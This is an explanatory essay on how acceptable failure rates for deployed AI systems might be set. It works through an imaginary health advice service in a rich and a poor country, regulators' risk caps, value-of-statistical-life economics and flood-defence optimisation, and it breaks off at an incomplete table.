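# Whose risk tolerance should set acceptable failure rates for deployed AI systems

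## What an acceptable failure rate is and how one is chosen

An acceptable failure rate is the highest rate of harmful mistakes at which a society, a regulator or a company will let a system operate. Every AI system that gives medical advice, reads X-rays or drives a car makes some harmful mistakes, so anyone who puts one into service has accepted some rate, even if they never wrote it down. Nuclear engineers developed formal ways of setting such limits during the Cold War, and aviation and workplace regulators have their own. With AI, though, a company can offer the same software at the same time to people with very different incomes and access to doctors, which raises the questions of whether one limit should hold for all of them and whose risk tolerance should set it.

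Take a health advice service. People describe their symptoms, and the system tells them either to look after themselves at home or to see a doctor. It handles one million consultations a year in a rich country with many doctors, and another million in a poor country with few. The software is the same in both. (The figures for this service are imaginary, to keep the arithmetic easy.)

### What "99% accurate" leaves out

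Suppose the company advertises the service as 99% accurate. In a million consultations, it then gives wrong advice 10,000 times. Whether that is alarming depends on what the wrong advice does to people, and much of it may do very little, such as sending someone with a cold to a doctor unnecessarily. The *failure rate* is the share of uses in which the system makes an error serious enough to harm someone. If 1,000 of the 10,000 wrong answers hurt the person who asked, the failure rate is 1 in 1,000.

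Two more quantities turn that rate into a toll. *Exposure* is the number of uses, here a million a year. *Harm per failure* is how bad a typical failure is; suppose that one harmful failure in fifty kills the patient, and leave non-fatal injuries aside. *Expected harm* is the product of all three:

expected harm = exposure × failure rate × harm per failure

1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/50 = 20 deaths a year

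*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes severity times likelihood as the usual measure of risk in safety-critical industries. Risk also depends on exposure, because a service can become safer per use and still cause more harm in total. If the rate of fatal failures falls tenfold while use grows a hundredfold, ten times as many people die.

There is a further problem with the accuracy figure, which is that it adds together two quite different mistakes. The system can send home someone who is seriously ill (a missed illness), or it can send someone to the doctor who didn't need to go (a false alarm). Suppose 20,000 of the million consultations come from people who are seriously ill, and that one in a hundred of the illnesses the system misses ends in death. Here are three versions of the service:

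| Version | Accuracy | Missed illnesses | False alarms | Deaths from missed illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells everyone to stay at home | 98% | 20,000 | 0 | 200 |
| Slow to send people to a doctor | 99% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90 |
| Quick to send people to a doctor | 99% | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20 |

A program that reassures everybody is 98% accurate. Two versions with the same accuracy differ more than fourfold in deaths. The bottom row shows the service described above. Half of its 2,000 missed illnesses clear up or are found in time, and the other 1,000 cause harm, including 20 deaths.

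The 8,000 false alarms should be counted separately. At thirty patients a day, they take up more than a full working year of one doctor. The rich country has enough doctors for this to matter little. In the poor country it takes care away from other patients, some of them seriously ill, who may never have used the service. Missed illnesses probably also do more harm there, since a patient who gets worse may have nobody else to turn to. The same failure rate can therefore mean different amounts of expected harm in the two countries, and on this count the poor country has reason to want the *stricter* limit. The calculations below keep harm per failure equal in both countries to examine one factor at a time.

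### Risk tolerance, and a price for it

Whether 20 deaths a year are too many depends on *risk tolerance*, which is how much chance of harm a person or a society accepts in return for a benefit or a saving. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it slightly differently, as an organisation's or "AI actor's" "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". This definition appears in *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST is now revising.

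The objectives in that definition belong to the company, but the patient with the missed illness bears most of the risk. NIST notes that whatever risk remains after precautions falls on users and affected communities, but it prescribes no level of tolerance. Where no established guidelines exist, it asks organisations to define a reasonable level themselves. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, define the same term as the total risk that *society* will accept from AI systems, and they want regulators to set it through democratic processes. Until that happens, they argue, developers set a tolerance anyway through the precautions they choose to take or skip, and outsiders mostly can't tell what it is.

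Whoever holds that right still needs a way to find out what risks people accept. Economists look at what people would pay to reduce a risk. Suppose each person in a city of 100,000 would pay at most 10 dollars to cut their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay one million dollars and could expect one fewer death. That million is the *value of a statistical life* (VSL), which is the most a person would pay for a small cut in the chance of dying (their *willingness to pay*) divided by the size of the cut. Here, that is 10 dollars divided by 1/100,000.

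The name misleads people, because nobody in the example has put a price on a particular life. *Reducing risks, protecting people* is a 2001 account of how Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), makes decisions. It gives a figure of about £1 million for preventing one death. HSE took the figure from the government's appraisal of road schemes and warned that it is neither the value society puts on a real person nor the right compensation for losing one. HSE also thought higher figures were appropriate for risks to which people seem especially averse.

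The value of a statistical life (VSL) reflects both how much people fear death and how much money they have. Two people may dread an early death equally, but the one with a tenth of the income will still offer less to avoid it, because rent and food come first. A low VSL is therefore weak evidence that someone minds danger less.

### A cap, a balance or a comparison

A *safety threshold* is the failure rate above which a system may not be deployed. Regulators have three main ways of setting one, each based on its own assumption about whose risk tolerance counts.

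The simplest way to set an acceptable failure rate is to cap the risk to any one person. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) calls this an equity-based criterion because it starts from the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. HSE set the upper limit at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for society's benefit, and at 1 in 1,000 for workers. Above that limit, a risk is unacceptable whatever the activity's benefits, barring exceptional reasons. Below 1 in a million a year, it is "broadly acceptable". In between, operators must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), bases its own criteria on these. The draft edition of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) sets the upper and lower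 limits for death in a radiation accident at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year for any person, on or off the site.

Ziosi and colleagues quote those two nuclear figures "per plant-year", but ONR states them as one person's yearly risk. The difference matters a lot for a service that people use repeatedly. The health service causes one death per 50,000 consultations. Someone who consults it twice a year runs a yearly risk of 1 in 25,000, which is inside the tolerable band. Someone with a chronic illness who consults it ten times a year runs a risk of 1 in 5,000, which is twice the limit. The failure rate would have to stay below 1 in 400 to keep the first person within the limit, and below 1 in 2,000 to keep the second within it. People without a doctor will presumably use the service more, so an equal limit on personal risk would require a *lower* failure rate in the poor country.

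A cap on individual risk is also the same whether a system has a thousand users or a hundred million, so it doesn't account for total exposure. ONR therefore adds two separate thresholds for accidents that kill 100 people or more, at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year. An AI service would need something similar, because one faulty update could give bad advice to everyone who logs in that afternoon. US aviation regulators cap the failure rate of the aircraft instead of the risk to each person. Campos and colleagues report that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

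Formally, a cap expresses nobody's tolerance in particular. A patient who would gladly run a 1 in 5,000 risk to get some advice rather than none has no say in it. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) trace the numbers to Chauncey Starr, the American nuclear engineer who pioneered this kind of risk analysis. Starr recommended an upper bound for nuclear power of about 1 in 10,000 deaths per person per year because that matched the risks of routine living that people normally accept. If that is the justification, it awkwardly implies a higher cap in countries where daily life is more dangerous. HSE conceded the general point when it wrote that "what is unacceptable in one society may be tolerable in another".

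Such thresholds also change over time. In a July 2026 consultation, ONR (2026) proposed raising from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year the off-site radiation dose below which its inspectors stop asking for improvements. It also said it would update its risk framework again after a government expert panel on nuclear risk had reported.

A second way to set a threshold is to weigh the cost of more safety against the harm it prevents, which HSE calls a utility-based criterion. Suppose the company could hire nurses to ring back doubtful cases, and that this would prevent 5 of the 20 deaths at a cost of 4 million dollars a year, or 800,000 dollars per death prevented. The nurses are worth hiring if the value of a statistical life (VSL) is set at one million dollars, but not if it is set at 100,000, in which case the service continues at the higher failure rate. Applying the same test to each possible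 precaution gives the best failure rate under this criterion.

*Managing risks to the public*, the UK government's guidance on appraising safety measures, treats cost-benefit analysis as a way to assess how much society wants to devote to reducing the risk of death, given limited resources. This rule uses the risk tolerance of the people at risk, but only as far as they express it in money, so it makes the standard depend on income. Lower incomes don't always loosen the standard, though. Nurses' wages are also lower in the poor country, and if the callbacks cost 400,000 dollars a year there, each death prevented costs 80,000 dollars and the callbacks pass even at the lower VSL.

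HSE objects that a pure cost-benefit balance sets no upper limit on risk, so a large enough benefit can justify any risk to anyone. It allows regulators to deliberately favor safety by requiring a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high or harms are hard to measure, and both problems tend to arise with new AI systems. NIST also warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real use.

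The remaining approach compares the system with what its users would have had without it, called the *comparator*. European transport regulators have a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), under which a new system may bring no more risk than the existing one. In the rich country, the health service's 20,000 seriously ill users would otherwise have gone to doctors, who would have missed, say, 500 of them, and 5 would have died. With the service, 20 die, so it fails the test. In the poor country, half of the 20,000, say, would have had no diagnosis in time, and 100 would have died. If the few clinics can treat the people the service picks out, which is a big assumption, the service saves 80 lives and passes. The acceptable failure rate is therefore 1 death per 4,000 seriously ill people in the rich country and 1 per 200 in the poor one, a twentyfold gap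 even though the calculation doesn't use anyone's income.

Setting an acceptable failure rate by comparison treats the status quo as tolerable, but people who live with a danger may never have accepted it. A village without a doctor hasn't chosen 100 deaths. People also disagree about whether human performance is a fair standard. NIST thinks that AI systems meant to replace human work need some human baseline, but admits that one is hard to construct because machines perform tasks differently. Khlaaf and Myers West, writing about military uses, reject average human performance as a measure of acceptable risk because AI fails in ways "distinctly and unpredictably different" from people. That objection has some force for a health service, because a doctor's mistakes affect that doctor's patients, while a software fault can affect everybody's. But it seems to me more a reason to count the AI's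 failures differently than to ignore the doctors' mistakes. Baselines also drift. Ziosi and colleagues report that AI developers measure their systems against humans, their own previous model or a competitor's, so each release can look only slightly riskier than the last while the total risk keeps rising.

Few regulators rely on one rule alone. HSE's framework caps risk at the top, balances costs and benefits below the cap, and calls for state-of-the-art precautions at every level. This last criterion resembles a comparison, but the benchmark is the best anyone can do instead of what the user has now. That difference matters when the user currently has nothing.

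### Poorer, or without an alternative

A *differential standard* is a safety threshold that is looser in one place than in another for the same kind of system. The example contains two separate reasons for one. People in the poor country would pay less for safety, so a cost-benefit analysis may justify less of it. They also have few doctors, so a flawed service may still be better than the care they have now. In practice poverty and a shortage of doctors go together, so a company that wants a looser standard can switch from one reason to the other without anybody noticing.

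Unmet need (the harm people suffer because a service is missing or poor) and willingness to pay can favor looser thresholds in different places. A well-paid mining town a day's drive from the nearest clinic has no alternative and a high value of a statistical life (VSL), while a poor district beside a good free hospital has an excellent alternative and a low VSL. Someone who thinks only unmet need can justify a looser threshold would allow one in the mining town but not in the poor district. Someone who relies on willingness to pay would do the reverse.

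The two reasons also justify different things. Suppose the company has a safer version of its software that costs no more to run. The balance rule requires the company to switch to it, however low the local VSL, because the extra safety is free. The lack of a doctor is a good reason to prefer either version to no service, but it is no reason to prefer the flawed version to the safer one.

If the safer version costs more, the low VSL becomes relevant, but much depends on who keeps the savings from using the cheaper version. If the price falls, patients get something for the extra risk and may well consider it a fair trade. If the price stays the same, they carry the risk and the company keeps the savings.

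## Deriving a failure rate from the cost and value of safety

Hiring nurses to call back doubtful cases was one precaution, but a company has many ways to make its system safer. Under the balance rule, somebody would have to weigh the cost of each against the value of a statistical life (VSL). Anyone who knows how the VSL depends on income and how much it costs to lower the failure rate can use a little calculus to weigh them all at once.

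### What people give up for a better chance of living

Economists derive the value of a statistical life (VSL) from a simple choice. Let c be a person's consumption, their spending in a year, and let u(c) be their utility, a number for how good life is at that level of spending. Death has a utility of zero. The marginal utility, u'(c), is how much utility rises with one more dollar of spending.

Suppose the person can pay m dollars to cut their chance of dying this year by a small amount d. They gain d × u(c), because they become slightly more likely to have their life at all. They lose m × u'(c), because they have m fewer dollars to enjoy it with. At the most they would pay, the gain equals the loss, so m/d = u(c)/u'(c). The left-hand side is willingness to pay divided by the size of the cut, which is the VSL:

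VSL = u(c)/u'(c)

A value of a statistical life (VSL) of $6 million means that being alive is worth six million times as much to someone as one additional dollar.

As people get richer, life gets better, so u(c) rises. An extra dollar also matters less to them, so u'(c) falls. Both changes push the VSL up, and the size of the combined effect is the *income elasticity of the VSL*, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by one percent. If people spend what they earn, it works out as:

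income elasticity of the VSL = relative risk aversion + c·u'(c)/u(c)

*Relative risk aversion* is the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises by 1 percent. The name comes from gambling, because people who value each extra dollar much less than the last turn down risky bets. The second term is the percentage by which utility itself rises. If relative risk aversion is 1.5 and the second term is 0.2, a person whose income grows by 1 percent will pay 1.5 + 0.2 = 1.7 percent more for the same cut in risk.

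If the income elasticity is one, rich and poor people give up the same share of income for a given cut in the risk of death. Above one, the share grows with income. Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, start from an average American in 2007, who had an income of 46,000 dollars and would pay 630 dollars, or 1.4 percent of it, to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk. The average income in Sub-Saharan Africa was about 1,900 dollars, and nobody that poor would plausibly pay 630 dollars, a third of their income. With an elasticity of one, a person with that income would pay 26 dollars, again 1.4 percent. With an elasticity of 1.5, they would pay about 5 dollars, or 0.3 percent.

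Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, use this mechanism to explain why the share of US resources going to health care rose from 5.2 percent in 1950 to 15.4 percent in 2000. A third car adds little to the life of someone who has two, while an extra year of life gives them another year to enjoy everything they own. So as people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on living longer. Jones (2011), in *Life and Growth*, extends the idea and argues that a rich enough society may choose safety over faster growth.

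The result depends on relative risk aversion. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers values from 0.7 to 2 and favors those above one. If relative risk aversion is above one, the elasticity must be too, because the second term is positive as long as life is worth living. With the utility functions economists normally use, the elasticity can be below one only if relative risk aversion is below one and people would value being alive even with nothing to spend.

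The formula is unreliable for very low incomes. As consumption falls towards subsistence, u(c) approaches zero in these models, and so does the VSL. *The Economics of p(doom)* avoids the problem by assuming that consumption stays above a subsistence minimum, which is reasonable in a model of humanity as a whole but less so for the poorest users of a health service. Surveys and wage data, covered in the next section, are a better guide to what poor people would pay.

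### The failure rate with the lowest total cost

In the health advice example, the service handles N consultations a year with a failure rate of p, and a share q of failures kill the patient. If V is the value placed on each death averted, the expected annual loss is N·p·q·V.

Against that stands the cost of safety work. Suppose it costs a·ln(1/p) dollars a year to reach failure rate p, where ln is the natural logarithm and a is a number that sets how expensive safety is. This curve has a convenient property, which is that every tenfold cut in failures costs the same, namely 2.3 × a. Adding the two:

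total cost = a·ln(1/p) + N·p·q·V

Cutting p by one percent costs one percent of a, and it saves one percent of N·p·q·V. The company should keep cutting as long as the saving is larger, and stop when the two are equal. That happens at:

p* = a/(N·q·V)

The best failure rate is higher when safety work is expensive, and lower when the service has more users, deadlier failures or users with a higher VSL. Suppose a is 1 million dollars, N is 1 million consultations and q is 1 percent (half the share assumed earlier). The best rate is then about 1.2 failures per 100,000 uses in the rich country, where V is 8.5 million dollars, and about 1.2 per 1,000 in the poor one, where V is 85,000 dollars. An elasticity of 2 produces this hundredfold gap in V when one country has ten times the income of the other. The cost function and all these figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the value of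 a for a health advice service.

The stricter rate means 0.12 expected deaths a year, and the looser one means about 12. Safety work costs 11.4 million dollars in the rich country and 6.7 million in the poor one. The poor country could avoid nearly all of its 12 expected deaths by spending another 4.6 million, or roughly 400,000 dollars a death, but under the formula this isn't worth it because its V is only 85,000 dollars.

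Oddly, individual patients in the two countries also count as equally well protected under this calculation. Each consultation carries a 1 in 8.5 million chance of death in the rich country and a 1 in 85,000 chance in the poor one, and in both places the patient would pay exactly one dollar to eliminate that risk, though a dollar is a much larger part of the poorer patient's income.

This method comes from flood defence. In February 1953 the sea broke through the dikes of the south-western Netherlands and killed more than 1,800 people, and the government asked mathematicians in Amsterdam how high the new dikes should be. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, van Dantzig (1956) added the cost of raising the dikes to the expected losses from future floods and looked for the height that minimised the total. Each extra metre cost about the same and cut the chance of a flood by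 the same factor, so the cost of safety was logarithmic in the chance of a flood, as in the health example.

TU Delft's *Optimization Example*, a Dutch engineering textbook, calculates the optimal flood probability for South Holland. Cutting the chance of a flood tenfold required about 0.76 metres of extra dike height, which cost roughly 30 million guilders, and the polder behind the dike was worth 24 billion guilders. The optimum was 1 in 125,000 a year. Politicians then chose a much looser standard, with dikes built for a water level expected once in 10,000 years. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), few regulators seem to have done a systematic calculation of this kind.

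Van Dantzig was uneasy about putting a value on lives. Any value that people would accept as a general norm barely raised the calculated dike height, because height grows only with the logarithm of V. He concluded that choosing the value required "a decision by the responsible authorities rather than by scientists".

The best support for using the logarithmic curve for AI is an engineer's rule of thumb. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that every "nine" of reliability (from 90 to 99 percent, then to 99.9) takes the same amount of work, and that his team got through two or three of them in five years. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) adds that errors compound when a system works in steps, so a hundred-step task done at 99 percent reliability per step succeeds only 37 percent of the time. To keep the whole task at failure rate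 p, each step would have to fail a hundred times less often. This adds 4.6 × a to the cost whatever p is, so the best failure rate doesn't change.

A different curve would narrow the gap between the countries. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) assumes that accidents fall as a power of the amount of safety training data, much as language model errors usually do. If ten times the data gives a tenth of the accidents, each additional nine of reliability costs ten times as much as the one before. The best failure rate is then inversely proportional to the square root of V, so a hundredfold difference in V justifies only a tenfold difference in failure rates. If accidents fall more slowly than that, the gap shrinks further.

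Whichever curve applies, p* is the best rate for a service that is worth running. Another chapter of the same textbook, TU Delft's *Economic Optimization*, notes that even the optimum can cost more than doing nothing, so the planner has to check separately that the benefits exceed the costs. But passing that check isn't enough to make a failure rate acceptable. Van Coile and Pandey's *Investments in structural safety* gives the example of a town with a 1 in 10 yearly chance of flooding, where any dam between about 4 and 17 metres high brings more benefit than cost. A regulator who required only a net benefit would approve the 4-metre dam and accept deaths that a somewhat taller one would have prevented at a reasonable cost.

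### One system for both countries

So far each country has paid for its own safety work. Software companies don't usually work that way. They train one model, make it safe once and offer it everywhere. In that case there is a single p and a single bill of a·ln(1/p), while the losses add up across countries, and the total is lowest at:

p* = a/(q·ΣN·V)

Here ΣN·V is the number of uses in each country times that country's V, summed over all countries. With a million consultations in each country, the rich country's users account for 99 percent of the sum.

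| | Best failure rate | Safety work, dollars a year | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country, own system | 1.2 per 100,000 | 11.4 million | 0.12 |
| Poor country, own system | 1.2 per 1,000 | 6.7 million | 11.8 |
| One system for both | 1.2 per 100,000 | 11.4 million | 0.23 |

Sharing saves 6.7 million dollars a year and more than eleven lives, all of them in the poor country. (How to divide the bill is a separate matter, which comes up in the dispute over valuing lives by national income.)

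Adding a country to the sum can only lower the best failure rate, however poor its people are. If the poor country had 100 million consultations and the rich country one million, the poor country's users would together count for as much as the rich country's, and the best rate would halve to 0.6 per 100,000.

Markets may not reach the shared optimum, though. Tsoy models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The provider's safety work helps all of them, but the provider recovers only part of that value through its fees, so it may do too little. When the provider does more safety work, the firms do less, though the combined level never falls. Tsoy also assumes that the provider's general safety data is less useful for each firm's task than the firm's own data. General data is presumably also less useful to each country than the country's own data.

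The best failure rate can still vary between countries. Suppose the system was developed in the rich country's language, and speakers of the poor country's language suffer some additional failures. Finding and fixing those failures has its own cost curve, so the first formula applies with a local value of a. If that value is 50,000 dollars, the best rate of extra failures is about 6 per 100,000. Adding the shared 1.2 gives the poor country about 7 failures per 100,000, which is six times the rich country's rate instead of a hundred times.

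How much human backup is worth paying for varies more between countries, because every case adds to the cost. Suppose the system can pick out the 1 percent of consultations that contain half of its harmful failures, and a nurse who reviews them catches every failure. Each review is then worth up to 50 dollars in the rich country and 50 cents in the poor one. Nurses earn less in the poor country, but probably not a hundred times less. Review is also worth less if the nurse tends to make the same mistakes as the system. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that safety depends on the chance that the human and the AI fail together, so even a mediocre second check helps a lot if it fails on different cases.

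Monitoring is partly shared and partly local. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) loosely estimates that a basic outside audit of an AI developer costs 300,000 to 600,000 dollars, and the most thorough kind several million a year. One good audit can serve every country. If the poor country commissioned its own for 300,000 dollars a year, the audit would have to prevent three or four deaths a year to justify its cost at a V of 85,000. At the shared failure rate, the country expects about one death in nine years, so the audit would make sense only if the real failure rate there were about thirty times higher than believed.

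### When the assumptions fail

The formula treats the failure rate as known, but confirming a very low rate takes a lot of testing. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than 1.2 times per 100,000 consultations, testers need to see about 250,000 consultations without a harmful failure, against 2,500 for a rate of 1.2 per 1,000. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cautions that even these estimates are sensitive to the assumptions that failures are independent and that conditions stay the same. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models a system whose reliability drifts, so that over time the same reported confidence corresponds to a higher chance of error.

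Uncertainty about the failure rate makes the best target stricter. If the true rate is equally likely to be the measured rate, three times higher or three times lower, then on average it is 1.44 times the measured rate, and the company should aim about 30 percent lower. The error was larger for Dutch river dikes. TU Delft reports that dikes designed for a 1 in 1,250 yearly flood often turned out to have about a 1 in 100 chance of failing, because the ground under and inside them gave way before the water reached the top. Van Dantzig had tried to guard against errors in his constants by taking the most pessimistic reasonable value of each, which gave a dike height of 6.73 metres, but then judged that about 6 metres was safe enough. For the health service, an unexpectedly high failure rate is most likely in the country where developers have tested the system least, so the *measured* rate ought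 to be lower there.

The formula also uses the same V per death for every risk, however large. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019) explains that willingness to pay should be nearly proportional to risk only while the payment is small relative to income. When a risk is large, people need more money to compensate for each further increase, so V understates the harm and the threshold should be lower. The assumption is reasonable for the health service, where even a patient in the poor country who uses the looser system ten times a year runs a 1 in 8,500 risk, which they would pay about ten dollars to remove. The assumption would matter more for a system that made life-or-death choices for its users every day.

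The assumption that failures are independent is less secure. A faulty update with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100 people in an afternoon has an expected toll of 0.1 deaths a year, slightly less than the rich country's 0.12, so the formula would treat the two as nearly the same. Van Coile and Pandey hold that minimizing expected cost is rational and moral only where ruin is impossible, and that planners should rule out unacceptable losses before optimizing. Van Dantzig made the related point that flood losses grow faster than the flooded area, because past some point a country no longer has the resources to rebuild. A country with few hospitals would reach that point sooner, so correlated failures are a reason for a stricter threshold everywhere and probably for a larger tightening in the poor country.

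The derivation of the VSL assumes that a person gives up money for their own safety, but a company that sets the failure rate gives up money for the safety of others. In Tsoy's model, accidents cost firms money only through lost reputation and penalties. If a death in the poor country costs the company 10,000 dollars in fines and lost business, its profit-maximizing failure rate is 1 in 100, more than eight times the rate that the patients' own low VSL would justify. People who don't use the system can also get hurt, for example when criminals misuse it, and their losses should be counted, which lowers the best failure rate. For misuse thresholds, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes starting from expected harm and separating the harm AI adds from the harm that would have happened anyway.

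Public funding can instead raise the best failure rate. If the poor country's health ministry funds the safety work out of a fixed budget, and could otherwise save a life for 5,000 dollars by vaccinating children, then the relevant V is 5,000 dollars and the best failure rate rises to 2 in 100.

Finally, the formula counts only deaths. Suppose one harmful failure in ten leaves a lasting injury that people would pay 5 percent as much to avoid as they would to avoid death. Counting those injuries raises the harm per failure by half and lowers the best rate by a third. Illness that stops someone from working may do more damage where there is no sick pay, so the correction could well be larger in the poor country.

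False alarms work against this because the company's accounts omit the harm they do to other patients. The version of the service that referred people readily had 20 deaths and 8,000 false alarms a year. If one false alarm in 2,000 led to another patient's death, those referrals would add four deaths a year. A still more cautious setting with twice as many false alarms would add another four, so it would be worth adopting only if it prevented more than four of the 20.

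## How the value people place on safety changes with income

In the health service example, the poor country had a tenth of the rich country's income and, assuming an income elasticity of 2, a value of a statistical life (VSL) of 85,000 dollars. With an elasticity of 1, its VSL would be 850,000 dollars, and the best failure rate would be about 1.2 per 10,000 consultations instead of 1.2 per 1,000, a difference of ten or eleven deaths a year. Economists have been trying to measure this elasticity for decades, mostly with data from rich countries.

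### Wages and surveys

Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than safe ones, other things being equal. Suppose window cleaners run an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of dying each year compared with similar office cleaners, and earn 800 dollars more (these figures are invented too). If they knew the risk when they took the job, they accepted 800 dollars for it, which gives a VSL of 8 million dollars. In practice, economists using this *hedonic wage* method compare thousands of workers and use statistics to separate the extra pay for danger from the extra pay for skill, experience or union membership.

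The OECD's *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation* describes several well-known weaknesses of the method. It covers only people of working age, and it mainly measures the risk of sudden accidents. Workers may also misjudge how dangerous their job is. The results also depend heavily on the statistical model. One Australian study got 9.7 million Australian dollars from one model and 34.9 million from another.

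Economists often can't use wages to estimate the value of safety in poor countries. They need large datasets on wages and deaths in different sectors, which lower-income countries mostly don't have, according to the OECD's *Sources and characteristics of meta-data on VSL*. In many places these data can't be collected, because subsistence farmers have no wage and the deaths of workers paid in cash may never reach the labour statistics. Informal workers may also have less choice of jobs. If someone takes a dangerous job for almost no extra pay, economists would conclude that the person doesn't much mind the danger, when there may have been no other job.

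Researchers can instead ask people directly. In a *contingent valuation* survey, interviewers describe something that lowers the risk of death, such as a vaccine, and ask people the most they would pay for it. In a *choice experiment*, people choose repeatedly between options with different risks and prices, and researchers use the choices to estimate how much money a cut in risk is worth to the respondents. Surveys can cover farmers and pensioners as well as employees, and any cause of death. Their obvious weakness is that respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state or choose.

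Poverty makes it harder to measure how much people value safety, because someone who would pay 40 dollars a year for ten years may be unable to find 400 dollars today. An interviewer who asks for the whole sum at once is partly measuring the person's savings.

Respondents also have to understand small probabilities. They should be willing to pay nearly twice as much for twice the reduction in risk, but they generally offer less than that, so surveys that ask about larger reductions tend to produce lower VSLs. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* describes this as typical of survey studies. The problem occurs in rich countries too, but it is probably harder to deal with where many people have had little schooling.

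There is very little direct evidence from poor countries. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 2019 review by Robinson and colleagues found only 26 studies in low- and middle-income countries. Most came from the richer countries in that group, and none came from a low-income country. Two were African, a wage study in Tunisia and a survey in urban Sudan. The evidence has improved a little since then. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) lists 17 studies from low-income and lower-middle-income countries, with about 22,000 participants in 13 countries.

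### An elasticity of about one

The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, published in October 2025, is the largest meta-analysis of the VSL so far. It pools more than 4,000 estimates from 277 studies in 49 countries. The OECD based its recommended values on only the roughly 2,400 estimates published since 2009, reasoning that people's preferences and researchers' methods change.

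The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* puts the VSL at 8.5 million dollars for the United States, 8.4 million for the European Union and 7.1 million for the OECD's members as a whole. It is about 1 million for low- and middle-income countries and 2.7 million for the world. The OECD's 2012 recommendation for its members would be 4.6 million dollars after adjusting for inflation and growth, so the OECD raised its figure by half using newer studies and a different statistical method. A regulator who used the balance rule and followed the OECD would have cut its acceptable failure rates by a third, even if nobody had become more cautious.

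The figure for low- and middle-income countries is the weakest. It comes from 43 studies, and the OECD's *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates* gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.3 to 1.5 million dollars, before a final adjustment for income. The OECD wanted separate values for low-income, lower-middle-income and upper-middle-income countries, but it had too few studies and merged all three.

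The OECD estimated the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life (VSL) by plotting the logarithm of each VSL against the logarithm of the country's income per person and measuring the slope. The main estimates lie between 1.0 and 1.1, but the simplest has a confidence interval from 0.67 to 1.55.

The elasticity also seems to depend on where you measure it. When the OECD ran the same calculation within each income group, it got between 1.16 and 2.14 for low- and middle-income countries and between -0.6 and 1.5 for high-income ones. The negative values probably arise because incomes in rich countries are so similar that differences between studies hide the effect of income, not because people care less about safety as they get richer. The OECD judged these group estimates too fragile to use as defaults. It recommends an elasticity of 1 everywhere, plus a check at 0.5 for high-income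 countries and at 1.5 for low- and middle-income ones.

Other reviews came to results similar to the OECD's. In *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Viscusi and Masterman (2017) used 953 estimates from 68 wage studies in fourteen countries, none of them low-income. They found an income elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and slightly above 1 elsewhere. A year later they analysed surveys instead of wages and found 0.94 to 1.05 overall, with about 1 for poorer countries and 0.55 for richer ones. The OECD's older wage data came from Viscusi and Masterman, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. But when the OECD used only the newer studies, it still got 1.12 to 1.25.

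Theory also predicts a higher elasticity for poorer people. In standard models with relative risk aversion above one, the elasticity equals relative risk aversion plus a term that shrinks as people get richer. The elasticity therefore never falls below one, so estimates of 0.55 for rich countries don't fit these models. Either relative risk aversion is lower than most economists think, or the estimates are inaccurate.

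Studies that follow one country over time have also given inconsistent results. A survey in China in 2005, repeated in 2016, found that the VSL had risen 25-fold, which implies an elasticity of 3 if rising incomes explain the whole increase. They probably don't, since people may have become more concerned about safety for other reasons. Wage data from Taiwan between 1982 and 1997 gave elasticities of 2 to 5, but these fell to between 0.65 and 0.91 once the researchers accounted for workers choosing their own level of risk. In the Czech Republic, two identical surveys five years apart implied an elasticity of 0.77.

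Estimates can also vary with the type of risk. In a 2024 meta-analysis of Chinese surveys, Wang and colleagues recommended a value of a statistical life of $2.8 million for health risks and $0.4 million for transport. Taken at face value, this would justify a failure rate seven times higher for a self-driving car than for a medical chatbot in the same country. The OECD found no robust difference between types of risk in its worldwide data, except possibly for cancer, and advises against adjusting for risk type.

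### Carrying a value across a border

Most poor countries have no VSL study of their own, so analysts adjust a value from somewhere else, a practice called *benefit transfer*. The usual formula is:

local VSL = base VSL × (local income / base income)^elasticity

The table below starts from a base VSL of 8.5 million dollars and adjusts it for a country with one fiftieth of the income. For each of three elasticities, it shows the resulting VSL and the best failure rate for a health service that pays for its own safety work, with the same costs and number of users as before.

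| Elasticity | Local VSL, dollars | Best failure rate | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 million | 8 per 100,000 | 0.8 |
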